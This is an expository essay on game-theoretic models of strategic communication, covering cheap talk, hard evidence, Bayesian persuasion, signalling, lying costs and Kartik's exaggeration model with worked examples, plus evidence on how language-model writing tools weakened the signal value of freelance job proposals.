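# Costly lying, partial verifiability and falsifiable evidence in strategic communication

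## Cheap talk, hard evidence and the range between them

In game theory, strategic communication is communication between parties who want different things. One party, the sender, knows a fact that bears on a decision. The other, the receiver, makes the decision after hearing from the sender. For example, companies report earnings to investors, taxpayers declare their income to the state, and brokerage analysts rate the stocks of firms their own employer underwrites. In each case the sender may gain if the receiver believes something other than the truth. The receiver knows this, so it is not obvious why they should listen at all.

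Economists have mostly studied strategic communication under one of two assumptions. In models of cheap talk, messages cost nothing and the receiver cannot check them, so the sender can say anything. In models of hard evidence, the sender can withhold evidence but cannot fake it. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* (Kartik, 2008) describes these as the two ends of a continuum and places most real cases between them, where people misrepresent what they know but at some cost. Tax authorities audit at random and fine the liars they find. Managers who want to overstate profits must spend time and money on the accounts. Experiments also suggest that people dislike lying even when the lie itself costs them nothing.

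### Sender, receiver and equilibrium

The sender's type t is a fact that the sender knows and the receiver does not (many authors call it the state). The receiver starts with a prior, which assigns a probability to each possible type. The sender observes t and sends a message m, the receiver hears m and chooses an action a, and both payoffs depend on a and t. Messages also have literal meanings. Sobel (2019), in *Lying and Deception in Games*, assumes that for every set of types, the common language contains one message meaning "my type is in this set". The sender can send that message even when it is false, and the receiver need not believe it.

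In equilibrium, each side responds best to the other. The sender's messages are the best it can do given how the receiver reacts, the receiver's action after each message is the best it can do given what it then believes, and its beliefs follow from the sender's policy by Bayes' rule:

Pr(t | m) = Pr(m | t) Pr(t) / Σ Pr(m | t′) Pr(t′),

where the sum runs over all types t′. So the receiver knows the sender's habits, though not its type. Types separate when each sends its own message and so reveals itself. They pool when they send the same message, and the receiver then learns only that the type is one of those in the pool. If every type sends the same message, the receiver learns nothing and acts on its prior.

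Bayes' rule limits all persuasion of this kind. The receiver's belief that a claim is true, averaged over the messages it may hear, must equal its prior belief, as Little (2023) shows in *Bayesian explanations for persuasion*, an overview of the field. A sender can raise the belief with one message only by lowering it with another. The sender may still be able to change the receiver's decision, because that decision may switch only when the belief crosses some threshold.

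### The two benchmarks

In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Crawford and Sobel (1982) worked out how much information a sender conveys when it can send any message without penalty. In their best-known example, only the sender knows t, which is equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1. The receiver chooses an action a and loses (a − t)², so it wants a to equal t. The sender loses (a − t − b)², where b is its bias, so it wants a to equal t + b. Full revelation is not an equilibrium unless b is zero. If the receiver took every report at face value, a sender with t = 0.5 and b = 0.1 would report 0.6.

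Coarse statements can be credible even when exact ones cannot. Let b = 0.1, and let the sender say "low" when t is below 0.3 and "high" when it is above. The receiver responds with the midpoint of the interval, 0.15 or 0.65. A sender at 0.3 wants an action of 0.4, which is 0.25 away from both, so it is indifferent between the two words. Senders below 0.3 prefer "low" and senders above it prefer "high", and nobody has a reason to deviate. The receiver's average squared error falls from 0.083 without communication to 0.031.

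For any bias b, the same calculation puts the cut-off at 1/2 − 2b. The "low" interval shrinks as b grows and vanishes at b = 1/4. Splits into more intervals need an even smaller bias (three intervals require b below 1/12), so the sender's words carry no information when b is 1/4 or more. Kono and Kandori (2021), in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982) “Strategic Information Transmission”*, found incorrect statements in the original proof that interval equilibria exist. They gave a counterexample and a corrected proof, and the theorem still holds.

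Kartik traces the hard-evidence benchmark to Sanford Grossman and to Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981). In this benchmark, the sender may stay silent but may not say anything false, and the receiver, who knows that the sender is informed, treats silence as bad news. Any sender whose information is better than the worst possible therefore prefers to disclose it, and the receiver learns everything, even when the sender's bias would make cheap talk uninformative.

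### Lying and deception

Sobel separates lying from the damage a message does, so counting lies is not a reliable measure of the damage in such models. A message with the accepted meaning "my type is in this set" is a lie if the sender's type is outside the set and true if it is inside. If the set contains only the sender's actual type, the message is the whole truth. These definitions do not depend on how the receiver interprets the message.

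Deception, in the ordinary sense, means causing the receiver to hold a belief that the sender knows to be wrong. Sobel turns this into a comparison, since a receiver who knows less than the sender will nearly always be somewhat wrong. A message m is deceptive for type t if the sender could have sent another message n that would have left the receiver closer to the truth. Formally, the belief after m is a mixture,

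belief after m = p × (belief after n) + (1 − p) × ρ,

where p is below 1, the belief after n gives the true type some probability, and ρ is a belief that gives it none. With only two types this reduces to something simple: a message deceives if another one would have made the receiver think the truth more likely.

Letters of recommendation can contain lies that don't deceive, which Sobel calls puffery. Suppose every teacher calls a good student "outstanding" and an outstanding one "the best in years". An admissions officer who knows this custom can still work out exactly how strong each student is, even though the letters are false.

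In the opposite case, a man selling a used car knows from an inspection that the engine is faulty. He tells the buyer, truthfully, that the brakes are new and doesn't mention the engine. Many sellers never have the engine inspected, so the buyer cannot infer from his silence that it is faulty, and she still thinks it may well be sound. He has not lied, but he has deceived her by Sobel's standard, because he could have corrected her belief by showing her the inspection report. The hard-evidence benchmark does not apply here because it assumes that the receiver knows the sender has the evidence.

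Some philosophers count a statement as a lie only if the speaker means to deceive. Sobel leaves intention out of his definition and cites in support an experiment by Linda Coleman and Paul Kay, who wrote eight stories covering every combination of whether the statement is false, whether the speaker believes it is false, and whether the speaker intends to deceive. All three features affected whether people called the statement a lie, but they did so most often in the four stories where the speaker believed it was false. Sobel's account of deception is more open to dispute. One could instead compare the receiver's belief with what it was before the message, and then a partial disclosure that teaches the receiver something would not count as deceptive. Sobel rejects this test, partly because under it a sender can count as deceptive even if the message had no influence on the receiver's beliefs.

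The distinction matters particularly for cheap talk, where the choice of words is arbitrary. In the example with b = 0.1, a sender at 0.5 can say "my type is above 0.3", which is true, though not the whole truth. But all senders above 0.3 could instead say "my type is 0.9", and the receiver would take it to mean "above 0.3". Nearly all of them would then be lying, but the receiver would learn just as much. The literal meaning of a message begins to constrain what senders say only when lying is costly or someone can check the message.

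### A claim that is true one time in three

A smaller example makes the benchmarks easier to compare, and it can later be extended to include lying costs, detection and falsification. A sender claims that its product works. The claim is true with probability 1/3, and only the sender knows whether it is true. The receiver approves or rejects the product and gets 1 for a correct decision and 0 for a wrong one, so it approves only if it believes the claim is true with probability at least 1/2. The sender gets 1 from approval and 0 from rejection, whether or not the product works.

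With free talk, the receiver never approves. If one message won approval more often than another, every sender would use it, whether its claim was true or false, because all senders want approval and can send any message for free. All messages in use must therefore win approval equally often. The receiver's beliefs average 1/3, so after at least one of those messages its belief is 1/3 or lower and it rejects for certain. It must then reject after all of them. Little proves more generally that a sender who cares only about getting a higher action, and whose messages are free, never persuades a rational receiver.

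Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011), in *Bayesian Persuasion*, give the sender one additional power, commitment. Before it learns its type the sender fixes a reporting policy, the receiver sees the policy, and the sender cannot depart from it afterwards. Let the policy be to say "it works" whenever the claim is true, and with probability x when the claim is false. On hearing "it works" the receiver's belief is

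(1/3) / (1/3 + (2/3)x) = 1 / (1 + 2x),

which stays at or above 1/2 as long as x is no more than 1/2. The sender wants as many approvals as possible and sets x = 1/2. (At exactly 1/2 the receiver is indifferent, and the usual convention has it approve; a sender who worried about this could lie slightly less often.) The sender therefore lies in half of the bad cases and wins approval with probability 1/3 + (2/3)(1/2) = 2/3. No policy does better, because at least half of all approvals have to go to true claims, and only a third of claims are true.

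In Kamenica and Gentzkow's example, a prosecutor faces a judge, and the defendant is guilty with probability 0.3. The prosecutor designs an investigation that points to guilt in every guilty case and in 3/7 of the innocent ones. The judge understands all this and convicts 60 per cent of defendants.

| | A sender with a false claim | Probability of approval | Probability of a correct decision |
|---|---|---|---|
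| Free talk | says the same as one with a true claim, or as good as | 0 | 2/3 |
| Hard evidence | has nothing to show | 1/3 | 1 |
| Bayesian persuasion | lies half of the time | 2/3 | 2/3 |

The freedom to lie hurts the sender. A sender that can say anything never wins approval, while one that cannot lie wins it whenever its claim is true. Commitment is even better for the sender but does not help the receiver. Although the messages are informative, the receiver decides correctly no more often than if it had ignored them and always rejected. In Sobel's terms, a sender who says "it works" about a failed product both lies and deceives, because the receiver is left believing the product works with probability 1/2, when honesty would have left that belief at 0. The receiver still reasons correctly, and its beliefs are right on average.

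Everything in the last row depends on commitment. A sender who learns that its claim is false would still like to say "it works". If it can, the receiver expects it to, and the outcome is the same as with free talk. Kamenica and Gentzkow rule this out by assuming that the sender cannot distort or conceal a result once it is known. Their prosecutor is legally required to report the full outcome. Little considers full commitment a strong assumption for most conversation between individuals, and doubts that models built on it explain much about campaigns, partisan media or lobbying. He also notes that a small chance of departing from the policy does limited harm, because the sender can compensate by promising to lie a little less.

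### Where verification is partial

The cost to a sender of type t of claiming to be type t′ describes much of the range between cheap talk and hard evidence. In cheap talk, this cost is zero for every claim. Sobel represents hard evidence as a penalty K on any false claim, large enough that no sender would ever make one. If the penalty is finite, a sender has to weigh it against the gain from being believed, and whether lying is worthwhile may differ by type. In Kartik's model, for instance, the cost rises with the distance between the claim and the truth.

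The cost can also depend on chance. An auditor or a lie detector may catch only some false messages. If the receiver learns of the catch before deciding, detection not only punishes the sender but also changes what the receiver believes, including about the messages that passed. In other settings, only some types of sender can make certain claims. A person without a degree cannot produce a diploma but can still exaggerate her experience, so she can tell some lies at no cost but cannot tell others at all. Kartik dates the study of contracts under such limits to a 1986 paper by Jerry Green and Jean-Jacques Laffont.

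Finally, the sender may manipulate the evidence instead of the message. A car manufacturer can falsify what an emissions test measures by tuning the car to run cleanly only during the test, or it can pressure the laboratory to change the result.

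## Costly signals and costly lies

A receiver has reason to believe a claim if making it falsely would leave the sender worse off. The loss can come from the message itself, if sending it is costly and more costly for worse types, or from a penalty that falls only on false statements, so that a truthful sender loses nothing. Either arrangement can separate types, but a truthful sender is much better off under a penalty for lies than when it has to send a costly signal.

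### Paying to be believed

In *Job Market Signaling*, Spence (1973) considered employers who can see an applicant's education but not her productivity. Suppose that a good worker produces 2 and a bad one 1, that one applicant in three is good, and that competing employers pay each applicant what they expect her to produce. An amount of education e costs a worker e divided by her productivity, which is e/2 for a good worker and e for a bad one. Education does not raise productivity in this example.

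Suppose employers pay 2 to anyone with at least e* of education and 1 to everyone else. A bad worker forgoes education if 2 − e* is no more than 1, and a good worker acquires it if 2 − e*/2 is at least 1. Any e* from 1 to 2 therefore separates the types. LSE's *Signaling and Screening* (2009), a set of lecture notes on Spence, states more generally that if the cost of a signal is negatively correlated with productivity, there are infinitely many equilibria in which employers learn every worker's type. Economists usually single out the one with the least education, here e* = 1. A bad worker would not gain by acquiring more than that even if it got her the high wage, so employers have no reason to require more.

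At e* = 1, the good worker spends 0.5 on education and keeps 1.5, while the bad worker earns 1. The 0.5 is wasted because it only convinces employers that she is good. If nobody could signal, everyone would earn the average product, 4/3. Education therefore leaves the good worker 1/6 better off and the bad one 1/3 worse off, and average income net of education falls from 4/3 to 7/6. If more than half of all applicants were good, the average product would be above 1.5 and even good workers would be better off if nobody could signal, but one who stopped studying on her own would get a bad worker's wage.

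### A penalty for lies only

In *Credulity, lies, and costly talk*, Kartik, Ottaviani and Squintani (2007) use the term "costly talk" for messages that affect the sender's payoff directly as well as through what the receiver infers. Education in Spence's model also affects the sender's payoff directly, but every worker would choose none if wages did not depend on it. With lying costs, the least costly message depends on the sender's type, and in the simplest case it is the truth.

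Take a sender whose type is high with probability 1/3 and low otherwise. Its payoff is the receiver's belief that the type is high, a number between 0 and 1. A high type can say "high" for free, and so it does. A low type that says "high" pays a penalty L. If low types lie with probability x, the receiver's belief after "high" is 1/(1 + 2x), as it was after "it works" in the product example, and its belief after "low" is 0. Lying therefore gives a low type 1/(1 + 2x) − L, and honesty gives it 0. If every low type lies, the belief is 1/3, and lying still pays as long as L is below 1/3. Above that, some low types must stop, which makes the word "high" more credible and lying more attractive to the rest. The share of liars settles where the gain from a lie equals the penalty:

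x = (1 − L) / (2L).

| Penalty L | Low types that lie | Belief after "high" | Average penalty per sender |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | all | 1/3 | 0 |
| 1/3 | all | 1/3 | 0.22 |
| 1/2 | half | 1/2 | 0.17 |
| 3/4 | one in six | 3/4 | 0.08 |
| 1 | none | 1 | 0 |

A weak penalty is worse than none. At L = 1/3 the receiver learns nothing, as with free talk, but senders lose two thirds of what free talk would give them. Between L = 1/3 and L = 1, raising the penalty has only benefits. Low types get 0 whether they lie or not, high types get L, and total penalties fall because fewer senders lie. How much of the penalty is wasted depends on its form. A fine goes to someone else, while the hours a manager spends doctoring accounts are lost to everyone.

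At L = 1, honesty costs nobody anything. As in Spence's example, imitation would cost the bad type 1 and gain it 1, but the good type's signal costs 0 here, compared with 0.5 for education in Spence's. Types separate if imitation costs the bad type at least what it would gain and the signal costs the good type no more than it gains, so they can separate even when the signal costs the good type nothing.

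The example makes honesty look easy because it allows only one lie, and a big one. Kartik finds that when there are many types and small exaggerations cost little, senders still exaggerate however intense the lying cost is. A penalty of 1 also assumes that the sender has a conscience or that somebody can discover the lie, and the calculation leaves out the cost of discovering it.

### Burning money

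*Cheap Talk and Burned Money* (Austen-Smith and Banks, 2000) extends Crawford and Sobel's model by letting the sender visibly destroy some of its own money as well as send free messages. Burning a given amount costs every type the same, whereas education costs good workers less and a lie costs only the liar.

Burning money is useless in the two-type example. A sender of either type would burn up to 1, but no more, to make the receiver certain that its type is high. The types therefore separate only if the high type burns exactly 1, which leaves it with nothing.

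Burning can work in Crawford and Sobel's setting because there the types differ in what they gain. The higher the sender's type, the more it values a slightly higher action. Recall that the sender loses (a − t − b)², where b is its bias, and that the receiver wants the action a to equal the type t. Let the receiver expect type t to burn 2bt. A sender of type t that burns the amount expected of type s then gets

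−(s − t − b)² − 2bs.

The derivative of this expression with respect to s is −2(s − t), so the sender does best at s = t. Each type burns a different amount, so the receiver learns the type exactly, even when the bias is too large for words alone to convey anything.

With b = 0.1, the sender burns 0.1 on average, and its total expected loss is 0.11, including the loss from not getting its preferred action. That loss would be 0.093 with no communication and 0.041 in the cheap-talk equilibrium with two intervals. The sender would therefore prefer to be unable to burn money. It burns money anyway because a receiver who expects burning takes a sender that burns nothing to be type 0.

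*A Note On Cheap Talk and Burned Money* (Kartik, 2007) corrects a mistake in Austen-Smith and Banks's main theorem. They had claimed that any cheap-talk equilibrium can be changed so that the highest types reveal themselves by burning money, without losing any of the free messages that lower types use. Their proof omitted one effect of moving a cut-off between messages. The claim holds in standard cases, including the example above with its uniform types and quadratic losses, but in general one of the free messages may have to be dropped. The correction does not affect the result that burning money can lead to full revelation.

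Kartik also proved that, except in knife-edge cases, the option to burn money never makes words informative where they were uninformative without it. Austen-Smith and Banks had offered a counterexample, but some types in it would gain by deviating. So when b is above 1/4 in the uniform example, the receiver can learn from the amount burned, but the accompanying words add nothing. As the amount the sender can burn shrinks to zero, the only types that still reveal themselves are close to 0, and the equilibria approach those of cheap talk.

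### Honest signals in animals

Biologists also disputed whether honest signals must be costly. According to Amotz Zahavi's Handicap Principle, they must be. A peacock's train, for example, is a credible sign of quality because only a high-quality bird can bear the burden. Alan Grafen later published a model supporting the principle, and *Condition-dependent trade-offs maintain honest signalling* quotes his conclusion that a trait which signals quality "must be a handicap". Zahavi extended the principle to human language and art.

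Lachmann, Számadó and Bergstrom (2001), in *Cost and Conflict in Animal Signals and Human Language*, showed that honest signals can be free even when the interests of sender and receiver conflict. For a signal of strength to be honest, sending it must cost a weak animal more than it would gain. Weak animals never bear this cost in equilibrium, because they never send the signal. The cost to a strong animal can be anything up to what it gains, including zero. The paper constructs equilibria with free, honest signals for two standard models in biology, Grafen's and one of chicks begging for food. It applies the same reasoning to human language, where the words themselves cost next to nothing. The penalty example at L = 1 is another such case.

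Their argument implies that, to explain why a healthy peacock's train is an honest signal, a biologist has to measure how much the same train would burden a sickly bird. This is hard to observe because sickly birds do not grow such a train. The burden on the healthy bird is only weak evidence.

Some older predictions rest on a special assumption about costs. In the classic models of begging, a single cost function keeps chicks honest, and it is proportional to the fitness the parent loses by feeding them. Számadó, Czégel and Zachar (2019), in *One problem, too many solutions*, note that this holds only if the cost of begging does not depend on the chick's condition. Begging would then be a form of burned money. The burning schedule 2bt above is rigid for a similar reason, since a flatter one would tempt low types to imitate higher ones. *The Handicap Principle*, a critique of Zahavi's idea,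 rejects it as a general account of honest signalling. That still leaves room for handicaps where false signals go unpunished, because the cost of the signal itself then has to deter the weak.

### When a costly signal becomes cheap

A signal can remain informative when its cost falls. If education cost half as much for both kinds of worker in Spence's example, employers could ask for e = 2 instead of 1. A good worker would still pay 0.5, and a bad worker would still choose not to get the education. But if nobody could acquire more than 1, a bad worker could get the maximum for 0.5. Half of the bad workers would do so, and an employer's belief that an applicant with e = 1 is good would fall to 1/2. If education were free, every worker would get the maximum, and employers would learn nothing from it.

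A written job application has this kind of ceiling, because it cannot fit the job better than perfectly. Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, studied what happened to applications when language models made them almost effortless to write. Their data come from Freelancer.com, where employers post small tasks and freelancers apply with a short proposal and a price. The sample covers 2.7 million applications to about 61,000 coding jobs with budgets of $30 to $250, posted between January 2021 and July 2024. They split the sample at the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. The platform added its own tool for writing proposals in April 2023.

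To measure how well each proposal fitted its job, they had a language model grade it on nine questions. Five questions, which counted double, concerned tailoring, such as whether the applicant had evidently read the post. The other four concerned general matters such as relevant experience and clear English. A proposal got no credit for tailoring if the worker had copied it almost word for word from another of her own. On a subsample, the model's grades differed from a human reader's no more than two human readers' grades differed from each other. They measured effort as the time between a worker's first click on the job post and her application, which averaged about a minute and a half before ChatGPT.

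In that earlier period, a tailored proposal worked much as education does in Spence's model. Improving a proposal by one standard deviation raised a worker's chance of getting the job as much as cutting her bid by $26, when the average bid was about $149. A given worker's proposals fit the job better when she spent longer on them. Among hired workers, those who had spent longer on their proposals were also more likely to finish the job with a five-star rating.

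After ChatGPT, these links weakened or vanished. Proposals written with the platform's tool scored 11.9 out of 18 on average, against 5.2 for all proposals in the earlier period, and those on which workers had spent more time scored lower. Between late March and July 2024, a one-standard-deviation improvement in score was worth a price cut of only $15. Before ChatGPT, each extra point was associated with a 1.7 percentage point higher chance of a five-star completion, but afterwards it was associated with no increase. The later estimate comes from only 1,659 hired workers, but it is precise enough to rule out an effect as large as the earlier one. Scores varied more than before, so employers could still tell proposals apart, but the differences no longer reflected effort.

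Comparing the market before and after ChatGPT mixes the effect of losing the signal with the effects of other changes, such as the more than doubling of applications per job. Galdin and Silbert therefore built a model of the market before ChatGPT, in which more able workers find it easier to put effort into a proposal. They inferred each worker's ability and her cost of doing the job from her price and effort. They then simulated the same market without informative proposals.

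Employers in the simulation hire workers from the top fifth of ability 19 per cent less often and workers from the bottom fifth 14 per cent more often. Able workers tend to have higher costs, so they also lose out when employers rely more on price. Average wages fall by 5 per cent and workers' total surplus by 4 per cent, even though nobody spends time on proposals any longer. Employers gain slightly because lower wages outweigh the drop in workers' ability. Total surplus falls by only 1 per cent, so most of the harm is that work shifts from more able to less able workers.

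These shifts in hiring come from a simulation that assumes proposals convey no information. Employers in 2024 still paid something for a tailored proposal, so the real shift by then was probably smaller. Ability is also inferred, as whatever makes it easy for a worker to put effort into proposals, and is not checked against an independent test of skill. The data show only the use of the platform's own tool, which accounted for 14 per cent of later applications, so someone who pasted in text from ChatGPT is counted as having written it herself.

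Two field experiments reported in *Labor market signals* (2026) point in a similar direction. Language models improved cover letters, especially those of weaker applicants, but did not bring more interviews. They mainly improved standard passages that matter less to recruiters. Recruiters who learned that applicants were using such models put more weight on good letters written without them. Still, *Does AI Cheapen Talk?* (Cowgill, Hernandez-Lagos and Wright, 2026) shows in a model that applicants' access to generative AI can either increase or reduce an evaluator's mistakes. Spence's example suggests one way it could reduce them, since a tool that helped good applicants more than bad ones would widen the gap in cost that separates them.

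An applicant who invents a degree risks the same dismissal whether she or a language model wrote the sentence, so making writing easier does not in itself weaken the penalty for lying. But tailoring a proposal to the job was informative only while it took time, because no employer could punish an applicant for a proposal that fitted too well.

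## How exaggeration works when bigger lies cost more

Most claims can be exaggerated by degrees, unlike those of a sender with only two possible types, who can tell only one lie. A manager can overstate profits by 1 per cent or by 50, and the bigger overstatement takes more work and risks a heavier fine. Kartik added a lying cost that rises with the size of the lie to Crawford and Sobel's model. Almost every sender in his model exaggerates. The receiver knows this and discounts what it hears. Senders still exaggerate because the receiver would discount an honest claim too.

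His main example keeps Crawford and Sobel's types, spread evenly from 0 to 1, and their receiver, who wants the action a to equal the type t. The sender makes a claim m on the same scale, which literally means "my type is m", and it loses

(a − t − b)² + k(m − t)²,

where b is its bias, as before, and k is the intensity of the lying cost. The second term is new. The sender pays for the gap between its claim and the truth, and doubling the gap quadruples the cost. (Kartik's paper prints the quadratic cost with a stray minus sign, but its later equations use the positive cost given here.) If k is zero, talk is free.

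### Why full honesty fails

Suppose every sender told the truth and the receiver believed every claim. A sender who exaggerated by a small amount e would raise the action by e. The sender's loss from the action would fall from b² to (b − e)², a gain of 2be − e², but the sender would pay a lying cost of ke². When e is small, the gain is roughly proportional to e and the cost to e², so a small enough exaggeration gains more than it costs, however high k is. The best exaggeration is b/(1 + k), which shrinks as k rises but never reaches zero. With b = 1/2, it is 0.25 when k = 1 and 0.005 when k = 99.

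In the two-type example, a finite penalty stopped all lying because the only lie a low type could tell was a big one. A finite penalty also stops all lying here if types and claims come in steps. With steps of 0.1 and b = 1/2, the smallest lie gains 0.09 and costs 0.01k, so everyone is honest once k reaches 9. With steps of 0.01, k has to reach 99. Finer steps require a higher k, and on a continuous scale no finite k is enough to stop all lying.

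This result depends on the first small step away from the truth costing almost nothing compared with what it gains. *Selecting Cheap-Talk Equilibria* (Chen, Kartik and Sobel, 2008) also allows costs that rise in proportion to the lie, such as k|m − t|. Full honesty is an equilibrium when k is at least 2b, because the first step then costs at least as much as it gains. It is also an equilibrium if any lie, however small, has a fixed cost of at least b², the most a sender could gain by misleading a trusting receiver. With b = 1/2, the two thresholds are 1 and 1/4.

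The realistic shape of the cost depends on its source. Kartik considers it natural for each further exaggeration to cost more than the last. This happens, for instance, if auditors catch misreports with a fixed probability and the fine rises more than proportionally with the size of the misreport. Someone who feels equally guilty about any lie faces something closer to a fixed cost. Penalties may also have a maximum, and Bertomeu (2026), in *Private Languages*, cites Caskey's result that low types may then pool.

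### How much each type exaggerates

Now suppose that the receiver expects exaggeration. Let m(t) be the claim that type t makes, and suppose that each type makes a different claim, so the receiver can work back from the claim to the type. A sender of type t that makes the claim of type s then loses

(s − t − b)² + k(m(s) − t)².

In equilibrium it must do best by making its own claim. Setting the derivative with respect to s to zero at s = t gives

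m′(t) = b / (k(m(t) − t)).

The bias b in this equation comes from the sender's gain when the receiver thinks its type is slightly higher. Imitating the next type up adds more to the sender's lying cost when claims rise more steeply from type to type, and when the sender already exaggerates more, because the cost rises faster as the exaggeration grows. If a type told the truth, m(t) − t would be zero and the type just below could imitate it at almost no extra cost. Claims below the truth are also impossible, because a sender that understated its type could raise its claim, reduce its lying cost and get a better action from the receiver.

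Only the lowest type has no reason to exaggerate, since no type below wants to imitate it. Kartik therefore starts the solution at m(0) = 0, which is the cheapest way for the types to separate. The solution is easiest to read when solved for the type:

t = m − (b/k)(1 − exp(−km/b)).

The receiver can decode a claim m by subtracting (b/k)(1 − exp(−km/b)) from it. This amount is zero for a claim of 0 and rises towards b/k for higher claims.

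With b = 1/2 and k = 1, a sender of type 0.3 claims to be 0.67. The receiver subtracts 0.37 and chooses an action of 0.3, just as it would if it knew the sender's type. The exaggeration doesn't raise the action above that level, but honesty would leave the sender worse off, because the receiver would take an honest claim of 0.3 for the exaggerated claim of type 0.07 and choose an action of 0.07. The sender would then lose 0.53, all of it from the low action, whereas by exaggerating it loses 0.39, including the lying cost. The sender is like the teacher who must call a good student "outstanding" because every other teacher does, except that the sender also bears a cost for inflating its claim.

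### Where the claims run out

Exaggeration cannot continue up the whole scale, because no sender can claim to be more than 1. Setting m = 1 in the decoding formula gives the highest type that could still reveal itself:

1 − (b/k)(1 − exp(−k/b)).

This cutoff type is always below 1. With b = 1/2 and k = 1 it is 0.57, and types above 0.57 have no claim left that would distinguish them from lower types. Raising m(0) above 0 makes the claims run out at an even lower type.

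Types slightly below 0.57 could still reveal themselves but do not want to. To do so they would have to claim almost 1. For practically the same lying cost they can claim exactly 1, and the receiver then takes them for a typical member of a group that includes the highest types. In equilibrium, all types above some cutoff c therefore claim to be 1, and all types below c make their own separate claims. After a claim of 1, the receiver knows only that the type is between c and 1, and it chooses the midpoint, (1 + c)/2. A sender exactly at the cutoff must be indifferent between joining the pool and revealing itself:

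((1 + c)/2 − c − b)² + k(1 − c)² = b² + k(m(c) − c)².

The left side is its loss if it claims to be 1, and the right side is its loss if it reveals itself. With b = 1/2 and k = 1, the two losses are equal at c = 0.39. That type would have to claim 0.79 to reveal itself. Nobody makes a claim between 0.79 and 1. In Kartik's equilibrium, the receiver would respond to such a claim as if it came from type 0.39, so nobody gains by making one.

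If the lying cost k is low enough, even type 0 joins the pool. Telling the truth avoids that cost but reveals its type, leaving it with a loss of b². If it claims to be 1 like every other type, the action is 1/2 and its loss is (1/2 − b)² + k. It therefore prefers the pool if k is at most b − 1/4. With b = 1/2, the receiver learns nothing unless k exceeds 1/4.

| Lying cost k (b = 1/2) | Types that reveal themselves | Action after a claim of 1 | Receiver's average squared error | Sender's average lying cost |
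|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 0.50 | 0.083 | 0 |
| 1/4 | none | 0.50 | 0.083 | 0.083 |
| 1/2 | lowest 16% | 0.58 | 0.049 | 0.108 |
| 1 | lowest 39% | 0.70 | 0.019 | 0.113 |
| 2 | lowest 63% | 0.82 | 0.004 | 0.088 |
| 4 | lowest 81% | 0.90 | 0.001 | 0.054 |

A weak lying cost makes the sender worse off, as in the two-type example, and here even a moderately strong one does. The receiver's action is right on average, so the sender's expected loss is b² plus the values in the last two columns. For a sender with a bias of 1/2, this loss is larger at k = 2 than if lying had no cost, but smaller at k = 4.

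A less biased sender starts to gain from the lying cost at a much lower k. With b = 0.1 and k = 1, the lowest 86 per cent of types reveal themselves, and the sender's total expected loss is 0.019, compared with 0.041 under free talk split into two intervals and 0.11 when the sender revealed its type by burning money. Each type has to burn more money than the type below it, while the lying cost here levels off at about b²/k for most types.

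The receiver can instead let the sender choose the action. The sender then chooses t + b, and the receiver loses b². Wouter Dessein had shown that when talk is free and can convey some information, the receiver does better to hand over the decision. In the example with b = 0.1, the receiver would lose 0.01 by handing over the decision and 0.031 by listening. A lying cost of k = 1/4 reduces the loss from listening to 0.0045, so the receiver should keep the decision. Kartik finds, partly by numerical calculation, that the same holds for every bias once k is at least 1/4.

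### Very low and very high lying costs

As k falls towards zero, nearly all types make the highest possible claim, 1, so the receiver learns almost nothing from the literal claim. When the bias b is above 1/4, cheap talk also conveys nothing, so Kartik's model approaches the cheap-talk result. But a high enough lying cost can make a sender informative at biases where cheap talk would be useless. For any k, this holds for every bias from 1/4 up to, but not including, k + 1/4.

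With a smaller bias, types that all claim to be 1 can still divide into groups by what else they say. Kartik assumes that a sender can make the same literal claim in many ways and choose among them at no cost. A firm might publish an inflated earnings figure, which is costly to produce, with an explanation that costs nothing. Investors can then infer from the explanation which of two or more groups the firm belongs to, just as they could from "low" and "high" when talk was free. With b = 0.1, this happens when k is below about 0.22.

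As k rises without limit, exaggeration and pooling disappear. For large k, a typical sender exaggerates by about b/k, and the pool at the top is about 1.6b/k wide. With b = 1/2 and k = 100, senders exaggerate by about 0.005 and only the top 0.8 per cent of types pool. The total lying cost also goes to zero, because exaggerations shrink fast enough to outweigh the higher cost of a lie of any given size.

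### Silence and vague claims

Very high lying costs do not quite reproduce the hard-evidence benchmark, because a sender in that benchmark can also withhold what it knows. Kartik therefore adds the option to stay silent at no cost. In this part, he assumes the sender's bias is large enough that every type wants the receiver to think its type is 1.

His equilibria survive if the receiver takes silence as a sign that the type is 0. Telling the exact truth is also free and never gets a worse response than silence, so no sender gains from staying silent at any level of k. When k is close to zero, all senders claim to be 1 and the receiver learns nothing. When k is very high, nearly all senders reveal their types with claims close to the truth. The same model produces both the cheap-talk result and the hard-evidence result for a strongly biased sender.

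The argument also applies to vague claims. A sender of type 0.5 might say "my type is between 0.3 and 0.8". Kartik assumes that this costs nothing because it is true. A sender of type 0.2 that said the same would be lying, and one natural assumption is that its lying cost depends on the distance from its type to the nearest point in the range, here 0.1. The receiver responds to the range as it would to a claim of exactly 0.3. Type 0.5 therefore gains nothing by being vague, because saying "my type is 0.5" also has no lying cost and gets a response at least as good.

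In another equilibrium, every sender stays silent and the receiver ignores any other message. Kartik sets it aside because it fails a standard test of what a receiver may reasonably believe after an unexpected message. The receiver would have to disregard an exact claim even when lying costs are so high that almost no sender except the true type would make it.

### If there is no highest type

The pool exists only because claims have an upper limit. Kartik and colleagues studied the case in which types, and therefore claims, have no such limit. The same differential equation then has a solution for every type, and all types can reveal themselves at any positive lying cost. As the type rises, the amount of exaggeration approaches b/k. At an exaggeration of b/k, a slightly higher claim raises the lying cost by 2k × (b/k) = 2b per unit, which equals the sender's gain per unit from a slightly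 higher action.

When k is lower, the sender exaggerates more and bears a higher total lying cost. With b = 1/2 and k = 1, claims are at most 0.5 too high, and the lying cost approaches b²/k = 0.25. With k = 0.01, high types exaggerate by almost 50 and bear a lying cost of nearly 25, yet the receiver can still learn the truth by subtracting the exaggeration. If k is exactly zero, this equilibrium collapses because no exaggeration is costly enough to deter imitation, and the receiver can learn much less.

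Kartik and colleagues consider an unlimited scale reasonable for forecasts of a share or house price. It would not suit a military adviser who recommends how to divide a fixed budget between the army and the air force. The effect of a limited scale depends on its length relative to the bias. Types from 0 to 5 with a bias of 1/2 are equivalent to types from 0 to 1 with a bias of 0.1. At k = 1/4 and a bias of 1/2, the lowest 62 per cent of types reveal themselves on the scale from 0 to 5, while none do on the scale from 0 to 1. A school that grades only up to A would therefore be more likely to find its best students bunched at the top than a school with a longer scale, if teachers at both had the same bias and reluctance to inflate.

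### Credulous receivers

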